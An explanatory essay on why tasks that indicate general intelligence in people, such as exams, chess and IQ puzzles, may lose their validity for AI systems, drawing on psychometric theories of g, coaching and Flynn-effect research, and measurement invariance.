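# Why tasks that test intelligence in people can lose their validity for machines

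## What makes an exam, puzzle or game a test of intelligence in people?

Schools, employers and psychologists use exams, puzzles and games to judge people's general ability. Examiners seldom care about the tested skill itself, such as completing a pattern of shapes or translating a passage of Greek. The result matters because people who do well on such tasks tend to do well on others. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have set many of the same tasks to machines, and machines have mastered one after another. People have long disagreed about what these successes show. Some hold that a machine that passes a test of intelligence has shown some intelligence. Critics reply that passing the test never showed intelligence, or never showed it in machines, and are accused of changing the standard after machines have met it.

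Chess is the best-known case. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute-force calculation and denied that it involved any understanding. There has been a similar argument over large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) contrasts two positions. Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4 because it solved new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The AI researcher François Chollet had already argued in 2019 that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

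The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in her book *Machines Who Think*, and according to a popular saying, AI is whatever machines have not done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI, but people now consider them ordinary engineering. People may reclassify a task because they want to keep a special place for human beings, or because they learned something true about the task from the machine's success. Telling which requires knowing what made the task a sign of intelligence before any machine tried it.

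### How one score comes to stand for many abilities

The answer is statistical, and it starts with correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that states how closely two sets of scores go together. For each person, take the distance of the first score from the group's average, x, and the distance of the second score from its average, y. Multiply the two, add up the products over everyone, and divide by a term that puts the result on a fixed scale:

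r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

If people who score above average on one test mostly score above average on the other, the products are mostly positive and r rises towards 1. If the scores are unrelated, the products cancel out and r is near 0. Variance is the usual measure of how much people's scores differ, and r squared is the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 therefore accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

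In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported correlations among preparatory school children's marks, their musical ability and their ability to tell two tones apart.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
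| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen of Spearman's correlations are positive. Even the ability to tell tones apart correlates with performance in Classics, which is more surprising than the link between French and Classics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman's sample was tiny (his main figures for pitch rest on 22 children), but the pattern has also been found far from English preparatory schools. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that all 55 correlations among eleven tests were positive in a sample of 217 adults in Ecuador. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham examined data sets that other researchers had collected in 31 non-Western countries, and their university, UVU, reports that 96.9% of the data sets fitted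 the pattern of a single general ability.

When every test correlates positively with every other, a single dimension, which psychologists call the general factor or g, can summarise much of what the tests share. Psychologists find it with factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many tests, or with a related method, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. According to both Krakauer and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, this first dimension explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries.

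Principal component analysis and factor analysis give different figures for the share of variance explained, which matters when comparing results. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which draws on a large British health study, reports both figures for four tests with correlations between 0.30 and 0.41. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance and the general factor for 40%. The component includes some of the variance specific to each test, whereas the factor includes only the variance the tests share. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k and the factor's share is r. Four uncorrelated tests would therefore still yield a first component that accounts for 25% of the variance.

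The general factor, g, summarizes the correlations between scores on different tests. Researchers dispute whether it is also a cause, a single capacity at work in every test, but we can infer general ability from an exam without settling that. The inference does require g to be stable across different sets of tests, and the evidence for this is good. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large group of people takes two different and varied test batteries, the two general factors correlate highly.

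The philosopher of psychology Devin Sanchez Curry points out in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* that test makers threw out questions when people who did well on the rest of the test did not also do well on those. Test makers therefore created part of the agreement among IQ tests. They cannot have created all of it, because Spearman found agreement among Classics, music and tone discrimination without selecting questions to produce it. Curry also writes that IQ scores only weakly predict performance on tests of rationality and creativity, and do not predict performance on tests of prudence or social intelligence. The "general" ability that an exam indicates is therefore narrower than what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

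### Good indicators and poor ones

Even among people, some tasks reveal much more about intelligence than others. A test's g loading is its correlation with the general factor. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* cites work by the psychologist Arthur Jensen showing that the parts of a standard adult IQ test with higher g loadings were generally better predictors of school grades and class rank.

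School exams do well by this measure. Deary, Strand and colleagues, in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children from an ability test at age 11 to their national exams at 16. General ability at 11 correlated 0.81 with general exam success. The relationship was weaker for single subjects. Ability accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics, 48% in English, and only 18.1% in art and design, so an art grade alone is a fairly weak indicator of general ability.

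Scores on admission tests correlate with general intelligence about as strongly as scores on whole sets of exams do. Frey and Detterman (2004), in *Scholastic Assessment or g?*, compared scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, with a general factor drawn from a battery of military aptitude tests. The correlation was 0.82 in 917 people. In a second study, of 104 undergraduates, they compared the SAT with Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, and found a correlation of only 0.48. Much of the drop arises because undergraduates have already been selected for admission, so they differ less from one another than people in general do, and a narrower spread of scores lowers the correlation. After a correction for this, the correlation rose to 0.72. According to Frey (2019), in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, later studies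 have found correlations from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the sample and on how the researchers defined intelligence.

AI researchers chose chess partly because, for much of the twentieth century, it was seen as the model of a purely intellectual contest. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.24 between chess skill and four broad mental abilities. Ability accounted for about 6% of the variance in skill. The correlation with reasoning alone was 0.32 in samples of young players and 0.11 in samples of adults, and the adult figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The few correlations with full IQ scores averaged 0.10, with an uncertainty range of −0.19 to 0.38, but the average rose to 0.24 when a single group of elite young players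 was excluded.

These numbers probably understate the connection. The ranked players varied less in strength than chess players in general do. All the adults were ranked and most of the children were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. In the five studies that reported IQ, the average was 120.5, well above the population's 100. Serious chess players may well be more intelligent than most people, but among them, greater skill does not reliably indicate greater intelligence. A critic who decided after 1997 that winning at chess is weak evidence of general intelligence could have reached much the same view from data on people alone.

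After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for Classics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. The correction could overshoot (elsewhere in the same work it gave values of 1.01 and 1.04, above the possible maximum), so the order is more trustworthy than the figures. People had long protested that high marks in Greek syntax do not show that a man can command troops or govern a province. Spearman proposed measuring how accurately each exam indicates general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for the post compared with honesty, zeal or physical constitution. On this view, an exam in Greek can be a fair test for a colonial administrator who will never need Greek, but only because marks in Greek correlate with general intelligence.

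He also warned against reading too much into a correlation. He was not troubled that the best musician in the school ranked far from the top intellectually, because a correlation describes a tendency and even predicts how often exceptions will occur.

### What validity belongs to

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score for a given population. The standard account of its main forms goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955).

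Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something outside the test. For example, an employer might give applicants a block puzzle and later correlate their scores with their job performance. The employer doesn't need to care about blocks or know why the puzzle works. Construct validity is how well a test measures the unobserved ability it is said to measure. It becomes relevant when there is no undisputed measure to compare scores with, as is the case for general intelligence.

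Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to explain the difference between predicting an outcome and measuring a trait. A questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the questionnaire to predict sweating. The claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends and with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. Confidence in an interpretation grows as it makes correct predictions in situations that have little in common.

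Nobody can certify a test once and for all. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Here the principle is an inference from a score to a trait. They call such a trait a construct and define it as a postulated attribute of people. Its meaning lies in statements that people who have the attribute will probably act in a certain way in a certain situation. All the evidence for those statements comes from people.

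The same task, or a very similar one, can be more closely related to intelligence in one group of people than in another. Spearman's corrected correlation between pitch discrimination and general intelligence was 0.94 among children with practice in music and 0.72 among what he called "the uncultured". Among students at Columbia University, ten years of testing found almost no connection between laboratory tests and marks, with an average correlation of 0.06. Reasoning ability is more closely related to chess skill in children than in adults. Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, have a formal condition for comparing groups on one test, called measurement invariance. It requires that members of two groups with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores.

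Preparation can also undermine the inference from a test score to intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl report a distinction drawn by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's score and schoolwork improves too, the test is still a sound measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor one. This danger seems small for people taking the SAT. Frey, admittedly a firm defender of the test, reports that commercial preparation produces modest gains at best and that a high score is hard to get without high ability. Chollet objects that developers can raise a machine's benchmark score with built-in knowledge or training data without making the machine more intelligent.

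Benchmarks are much like intelligence tests. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, observe that the makers of both choose a set of tasks, fix a measure of success, sometimes weight the tasks, and rank the test-takers. Some benchmarks reuse entire human exams, but the correlations used to interpret the answers were measured on people, so researchers have to measure them again on machines.

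### The argument for revising a criterion

With these pieces in place, the case for changing one's mind about a test after a machine passes it runs as follows.

1. In people, success at certain tasks indicates general ability, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.
2. This correlation is a fact about people, and the task alone does not guarantee it.
3. A machine may succeed at the task and lack the other abilities that usually accompany success in a person.
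4. If it does, its pass does not carry the meaning that a pass carries for a person.
5. Someone who accepted the task as a criterion of intelligence may therefore revise it for machines without inconsistency.

Because the third step is qualified by "may", the argument on its own shows only that a pass leaves open whether the machine has the other abilities. It gives no reason to think the machine lacks them, so a critic who concludes from this argument that the machine is not intelligent goes too far. The opposing charge is that critics discover what is wrong with each test only after a machine has passed it, so that no success could count against them.

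The first step is sound for most school exams and weak for chess. The second depends on why abilities correlate in people, since machines that share the cause might also show the correlation, and on whether people ever have one of the abilities without the others. Experiments have to settle the third by testing whether machines that pass exams can do what the exams are meant to indicate, and whether abilities correlate across machines as they do across people. The fourth raises the questions of what exactly fails when a machine takes a test designed for people, and whether it matters how the machine came to pass. The charge of moving the goalposts is aimed at the fifth. Answering it requires a way to tell a justified revision from an evasion, and tests whose results both sides would agree beforehand to accept.

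## Why do human abilities go together, and when do they come apart?

Psychologists agree that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but after more than a century they still disagree about the cause. The cause matters for machines because we can expect a machine to show the same correlations only if it shares whatever produces them in people. Four explanations have serious support and account for the basic correlations about equally well, but they imply quite different things about a system with a different architecture and no childhood.

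### A single underlying capacity

Spearman thought that every mental test draws on one general capacity, g, which he pictured as mental energy, and on an ability specific to that test. The correlation between two tests then depends on how heavily each relies on g, which is called its g loading. If one test has a g loading of 0.8 and another 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Arthur Jensen defended a modern version, in which g is the common source of people's differences on all mental tests, regardless of a test's content or the skills it calls for.

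The theory that a single capacity, g, underlies human abilities is simple, and it explains why tests as different as pattern puzzles and vocabulary both have high g loadings. But nobody has found that capacity. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) list processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency among the candidates, and report that researchers do not generally accept any of them as the single cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that factor analysis always produces a general factor when all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, so finding one only restates that the correlations are positive. They argue that explaining the correlations by g gives only an "illusion of explanation" until someone identifies a process that g stands for.

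If the general capacity in Spearman's theory is a biological property, such as the speed at which nerves conduct signals, a computer lacks it, and the theory gives no reason to expect the computer's abilities to go together. If the capacity is something more abstract, such as the ability to handle complexity, a machine could have it, and a high score on a heavily g-loaded test might be good evidence that it does. But the machine might still get that score without the capacity. Jensen's g explains why some people do better than others at a task, and a capacity can explain those differences even if there are other ways to do the task.

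### Many small processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate in just the way Spearman described when no general capacity exists. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, imitated ten mental tests with 145 dice. A boy's score on each test was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145, 109 counted towards one test only. The other 36 counted towards several, as a process like visual memory might, but no die counted towards more than five of the ten. The correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share:

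r = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

One test had 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, which should be about 1 when a general factor is present, and got an average of 1.04.

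Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand. In his later theory, chance arranges them. The mind contains a large number, N, of small independent processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. Suppose that all the processes count equally, that the first test draws on a share p₁ and that the second draws on a share p₂. The tests then use p₁N and p₂N processes. On average, the second test also uses a fraction p₂ of the processes in the first, so the two have p₁p₂N in common. The dice formula gives

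r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If two tests each draw at random on half of 100 processes, they share about 25 of the 50 that each uses, and their correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. That is within the range Spearman found among schoolchildren, even though no general capacity is present. Tests that draw on fewer processes correlate less. If each uses a tenth of the processes, the correlation is 0.1.

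Thomson warned his readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two models and finds that they are still statistically indistinguishable, though they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

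Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, thinks that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory. √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, which is Spearman's product of two g loadings, and a process that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability. The algebra is right, but whether general ability comes in pieces matters a good deal when we ask if someone could have what one test requires and lack what another requires. In the example of 100 processes, a system that had exactly the 50 used by the first test would have everything it needed for that test but only about half of what it needed for the second. If g were a single capacity, such a system could exist only through differences in specific abilities.

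Sampling theory also faces empirical objections, and van der Maas and colleagues report three from Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to shared processes should impair other abilities too.

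If Thomson was nevertheless right, the correlations come from how human minds divide up the work of taking tests. A machine may do the same tests by other processes, with more overlap or less. We would have to work out the shares p₁ and p₂ afresh for the machine, because we couldn't infer them from the human correlations.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. The authors borrow their mathematics from ecology, where species that benefit one another can flourish together without any single cause of flourishing. Each ability grows according to

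dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when the ability reaches its own limit plus the contributions of the others, xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

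In a simulation of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, every ability had a limit, the level it would reach without help from the others. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a high limit for one ability did not make a high limit for another more likely. When the abilities did not help one another, the correlations between them were near zero. When each ability helped every other slightly (M = 0.05), the correlations were close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well. With this much help, someone whose limits are all exactly 3 ends with every ability at 12, and a high limit for one ability raises the level of all the others. The correlations stayed positive even when nearly a fifth of the links between abilities were harmful.

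Some evidence from early childhood fits this account. In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and their performance at 18. A later study of infants aged 7 and 12 months found much weaker correlations between subtests than researchers usually find in older children. The comparison is shaky, because most of what an adult intelligence test contains has no equivalent for a baby. Scores also become more stable as children grow, but this doesn't favor the account over a single underlying capacity, since the authors' simulation of such a capacity produced the same trend. They had not fitted their own model to real data, and they chose how strongly the abilities in it help each other.

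Mutualism accounts for the effects of brain damage better than sampling does. Short-term memory may be essential for learning a skill but unnecessary once the skill has become automatic. The two abilities would then correlate across the population, but an injury could still remove one without the other.

On this view, an adult's exam result is informative about their other abilities because all of these abilities developed together. A machine's architecture would matter less than its training. Its abilities might come to correlate for much the same reason as a child's do if practice at one kind of task improved its performance at others, but there would be no reason for them to correlate if it acquired each one separately.

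### A shared bottleneck

The fourth explanation, process overlap theory, comes from Kovacs and Conway. Many kinds of tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and resisting distraction. A verbal test also requires verbal processes, and a spatial test requires spatial ones. No single process is needed for every test, but executive processes are needed for so many that a person who is weak in them does badly on almost all tests.

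This resembles Thomson's theory, but it names the processes and treats the executive ones as a bottleneck. In the model in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a person must meet each kind of demand separately to solve a problem, and strength in one kind cannot make up for weakness in another. The probability of solving the problem is therefore the product of the probabilities of meeting each kind of demand. Someone with a 0.9 chance of meeting a problem's verbal demands and a 0.3 chance of meeting its executive demands has a 0.27 chance of solving it, and perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 0.3. The same person will struggle with spatial problems too, because those also have executive demands. When someone's executive processes almost never fail, success depends mainly on verbal skill for verbal problems and on spatial skill for spatial ones, so performance on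 the two can differ widely.

Abilities should therefore correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability. Kovacs and Conway cite two studies from 2017 that found this pattern. Van der Maas and colleagues reviewed the older literature and judged that researchers had not replicated the finding consistently. If the pattern is real, an outstanding score predicts a person's other abilities less well than a poor score does.

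Kovacs and Conway conclude that IQ is an index, like socioeconomic status, which summarises facts such as a person's income and university degree but doesn't cause them. The theory's main weakness is that the executive processes remain vague. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, which both co-wrote, concedes that they had treated the executive system as a black box.

The bottleneck comes from the limits of human attention. A person who tends to lose track of the question will do so in both algebra and Greek. A machine with different limits would fail for different reasons. Its abilities would still correlate if those reasons applied to all its tasks, but the reasons might instead vary from task to task.

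The argument's second step, that the correlation is a fact about people, holds under all four explanations because none of them makes the correlation a property of the tests. The explanations differ in how surprising it would be for a machine to pass an exam but lack the other abilities that go with passing in people. A follower of Spearman who thinks of g as an abstract capacity should be quite surprised, while a follower of Thomson should hardly be surprised at all.

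### When practice raises the score

The link between score and ability also weakens among people, and preparation is the best-documented case. *Retesting in selection*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 134,436 participants, found that people who retake a test of cognitive ability improve by 0.26 of a standard deviation on average. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread and is 15 points on the IQ scale, so the gain is about 4 points. The gain was larger when people were coached or took the identical test again, a pattern Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) also note. Deliberate preparation can raise scores further. In *De 'slimme' sollicitant*, an article on job applicants, Bloemers considers effects of half to a whole standard deviation, or 7 to 15 IQ points, quite normal. Frey's judgement that commercial preparation has only modest effects on the SAT may therefore not apply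 to the tests employers use.

If these gains reflected greater general ability, they should be largest on the subtests with the highest g loadings. Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found the reverse in a 2001 study. A passage from their later work, quoted in the online discussion *What does it take to show IQ gains?*, gives the correlation between a subtest's g loading and its gain as −0.08 after simple practice and −0.87 in both coaching conditions. Coaching therefore tended to raise scores most on the subtests with the lowest g loadings. The same passage reports a 2006 factor analysis in which the change in aptitude scores had no loading on the general factor.

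The team then carried out a meta-analysis of all the studies available in the Netherlands on repeated testing with Dutch, British and American batteries, limited to simple practice without training. The resulting paper, *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007), concluded that the score gains were not gains in g.

Comparing subtests cannot rule out a small rise in g itself, because a strong negative correlation between gains and g loadings shows only that the gains were smallest where g matters most. Conor Dolan, who helped develop the mutualism model, has criticised the method. The model gives another reason for caution, since an ability can have a high g loading either because it influences many others or because many others influence it. Still, a coached applicant and an uncoached one with the same score probably differ in general ability.

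### From one generation to the next

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend named after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. The encyclopedia article *Flynn effect* cites a 2014 analysis that put the rise at about 2.93 IQ points a decade on two leading families of tests. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that nearly a quarter of an earlier generation would have appeared "deficient" by later standards. Few people believe that so many of them had an intellectual disability, so researchers began to ask what the tests had been measuring.

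Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), compared people tested in different periods on five intelligence tests. They checked for measurement invariance, which means that people with equal ability can expect equal scores whichever generation they belong to. Invariance did not hold, so greater ability could not by itself account for the rise in scores between generations. Proposed causes of the rise include better nutrition, smaller families, more schooling and new test-taking strategies. New strategies could plausibly raise scores without raising the ability the tests are meant to measure.

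It is less clear whether general ability also rose. *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, a meta-analysis of 11 data sets covering 16,663 people, found a correlation of −0.38 between subtests' g loadings and their gains over time. The correlation for coaching is also negative, but much stronger. But a 2015 study of nearly four million people, also cited in the encyclopedia article, found that scores for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year, compared with 0.21 for acquired knowledge. Kovacs and Conway describe fluid reasoning as statistically almost identical to g. On that evidence, the part of intelligence closest to g rose fastest, which counts against the view that none of the rise in scores reflects a gain in general ability.

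The Flynn effect is relevant to machines because test scores became misleading only in comparisons between generations. Within each generation, people who did well on one test still tended to do well on the others, and psychologists could rank contemporaries much as before. If a test can be valid within each of two groups of people but not for comparing the groups, its validity for people is weak evidence that it is valid for comparing people with machines.

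### One outstanding skill beside broad deficits

Savants are people with one outstanding skill and broad intellectual deficits. Typical skills are naming the weekday of a distant date, playing a piece of music after hearing it once, and drawing in detail from memory. Many savants are autistic.

Some unevenness is normal, because human abilities are imperfectly correlated. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, about one in eight people who score two standard deviations above average on the first will be below average on the second. Only about one in 3,700 will be two standard deviations below average on it. A mathematician who cannot spell is an ordinary exception, but a savant is a far more extreme one. A single general capacity can account for savants only if specific abilities can also be very large.

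The other theories can accommodate savants somewhat more easily. In the mutualism model, abilities can compete with each other as well as help each other, and van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert in chess may leave no time for other specialities. Under process overlap theory, a savant's skill would have to make light demands on executive processes, or no longer need them after long repetition. Both explanations of savants are untested guesses.

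Someone who can name the weekday for any date in the eighteenth century is probably good at arithmetic, and most of us would assume so of a stranger. We drop that assumption when we learn that the person is a savant who cannot add up a shopping bill. Nobody thinks this is unfair to the savant or denies that the skill is real. We change our minds because we have independent evidence about the person's other abilities, and success with dates would not have justified the change on its own.

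The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for AI systems that far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). The comparison fits a chess program well, but it fits a machine that passes a wide range of academic exams less well, because the typical savant skills are narrow and lie mostly outside the tests with the highest g loadings. Human savants show that a remarkable skill can exist without general ability, but not that anyone could pass exams in law, medicine and mathematics without it.

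### How test makers renew their tests

Publishers of intelligence tests regularly change them in several ways. One might cite this to defend people who change the standard for machines, but some kinds of change are better precedents than others.

One response to rising scores is to set new norms. An IQ of 100 is by definition the average of a reference group, so when performance rises, publishers test a new sample and move the scale. A handbook passage quoted by Encyclopedia.pub describes the result as a long upward trend in the performance a person needs for any given IQ score. Raising the bar this way is uncontroversial because an IQ score only ever measured a person's rank among contemporaries. Most tests proposed for machines instead set a fixed level of performance. If someone claims that a machine able to hold an intelligent conversation would be intelligent, an improvement in machines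 is no reason to change that level.

Publishers also keep their questions secret, prepare alternative versions and withdraw any version that has leaked. Findings on retesting justify this, since people's scores rise more when they retake the identical test than when they take an alternative version. This is a good precedent for testing machines, because a machine trained on the questions is like an applicant who has already seen the test, and fresh questions are equally fair to both.

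Publishers retire a test when nearly everyone scores close to the top, because it no longer separates one person from another. Developers retire AI benchmarks for the same reason, but Krakauer observes that this happens within months, whereas human tests last for decades. He adds that AI laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that he considers absent from the testing of people. Coaching is surely a mild form of this loop, but the people being coached were not designed from the start to do well on the test.

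All these practices keep the same kind of task in use. A publisher whose pattern puzzles have leaked writes new ones, and still believes that pattern puzzles measure reasoning, because scores on the new puzzles continue to correlate with scores on other tests. Test publishers don't declare that the task never had anything to do with intelligence, as someone might when a machine succeeds at it. Nor do they tell people who did well on a retired test that their scores showed no ability.

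Research on the Flynn effect is a better precedent for doubting a machine's score. When a generation outscored its grandparents, psychologists did not take the scores at face value, even though the test-takers were human and had taken the tests honestly. They checked the gains across subtests and cohorts, and some of what they found suggested that part of the gain was real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that success at the puzzles in IQ tests correlates, at best, with one kind of cognitive capacity in one species. The findings of Wicherts and colleagues suggest that even this claim is slightly too strong, because the meaning of a score changed between generations of humans.

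## What fails when a machine takes a test made for people?

Psychometricians can say fairly exactly how a score changes its meaning when a test moves from one group to another. They start from a simple model of what goes into a score:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Ability is the unobserved trait the test is meant to measure, on a scale where the average person is at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The intercept is the expected score of a person with average ability. The loading is how many points the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Error covers everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses, poor sleep or a topic the candidate happened to revise.

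Suppose people's scores on a contract law exam follow 60 + 10 × ability + error. Someone of average legal ability can expect 60 points, and someone two units above average can expect 80. Suppose also that machines have an almost perfect memory for statutes, which adds 20 points to their scores and raises their intercept to 80. A machine of average legal ability would then score about 80, and an examiner using the human formula would place it two units above average. The loading, which is 10 for people, might also differ. If it were close to zero for machines, their scores would depend on their training data and hardly at all on legal ability, so a rise from 80 to 90 would be no evidence that a machine had become a better lawyer.

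In this model, measurement invariance holds when the intercept, the loading and the spread of the errors are the same in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the general condition, which goes back to a 1993 paper by Meredith, as

F(score | ability, group) = F(score | ability)

F is the distribution of scores, which must depend only on ability, not on whether the test-taker is a person or a machine.

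### What each kind of claim requires

Researchers usually check for invariance in stages, because the weaker forms are useful on their own. They first check whether the test has the same structure in both groups, meaning that it measures the same number of abilities and that the same questions go with each ability. For example, a word problem might test only arithmetic in one class, but arithmetic and reading in a class that is still learning the language. If the structure differs, researchers cannot compare the two groups' scores at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*.

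If the structure is the same, they check whether the loadings are too, meaning that a one-unit increase in ability raises scores by the same amount in both groups. *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* explains that equal loadings let researchers compare relationships across groups. For instance, they can test whether a trait is as strongly related to income in one group as in the other. To compare the groups' average levels, they also need equal intercepts. Otherwise one group could score higher at the same level of ability, as the machines do on the law exam.

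| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model A answered more of these questions than model B | Only that both took the test under the same conditions |
| Model A has more of the ability than model B | The same structure, loadings and intercepts across models |
| The ability goes with other traits as strongly in models as in people | The same structure and loadings in models and people |
| Model A has as much of the ability as a person with the same score | The same structure, loadings and intercepts in models and people |
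| Model A will do a job as well as a person with the same score | The same relationship between score and job performance in models and people |

A claim that a model has reached human level usually means that it has as much of some ability as a person with the same score, but the evidence is often only the score. Sühr and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on university admission tests with the distribution of human scores. The comparison is accurate for scores, but extending it to ability requires assuming equal intercepts, without which a model and a person of the same ability could have different expected scores.

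Even comparisons between models can be misleading. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. Sühr and colleagues point out that a developer could raise a model's average by training it further on law, and that calling this a gain in general intelligence would be absurd.

Researchers run these checks on groups that have far more in common than people and machines do. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument*, for example, compares veterans with non-veterans. Results from Norway show how much the checks can matter. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined intelligence scores from the Norwegian armed forces, which rose for a time and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the word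 comprehension and numerical reasoning tests, not to a change in general ability. Comparing only the total scores would have led to the conclusion that young Norwegians were becoming less intelligent.

### A strong correlation among machines can mislead

The last claim in the table, about doing a job, matters most in practice, and we can study it without assuming anything about hidden abilities. Take an exam in law and skill at handling clients' cases, and measure both in human standard deviations, with the average person at 0. Suppose the two correlate at 0.7 in people. The expected skill is then the exam score multiplied by the correlation, so a person with an exam score of +2 should be at

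0.7 × 2 = +1.4

People with the same exam score still differ in how well they work with clients, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71. The prediction for people who score +2 on the exam is 1.4 above the human average, which is 1.4/0.71 = 1.96 of these standard deviations. On a bell curve, 97.5% of them will therefore be better than average with clients.

Now suppose that machines average +2 on the exam and −1 in practice, that both measures have a standard deviation of 1 among machines, and that the two correlate at 0.9. The expected skill of a machine is

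−1 + 0.9 × (exam score − 2)

For a machine at +2, this gives a prediction of −1. The standard deviation around that prediction is √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44, so the human average is about 2.3 of these standard deviations above it. The machine therefore has about a 1% chance of handling cases better than the average person.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average exam score | 0 | +2 |
| Average practical skill | 0 | −1 |
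| Correlation between exam and practice | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Expected skill at an exam score of +2 | +1.4 | −1 |
| Chance of being above the human average in practice | 97.5% | about 1% |

The exam predicts practical skill better among machines than among people, accounting for 81% of the variance rather than 49%. A law firm choosing between two machines should therefore trust the exam. It should not use the exam to choose between a machine and a human applicant, because a correlation among machines only relates each machine to the average machine. It doesn't show how the average machine compares with people. In this example, a machine would need to score about +3.1 on the exam before we could expect it to match the average person in practice.

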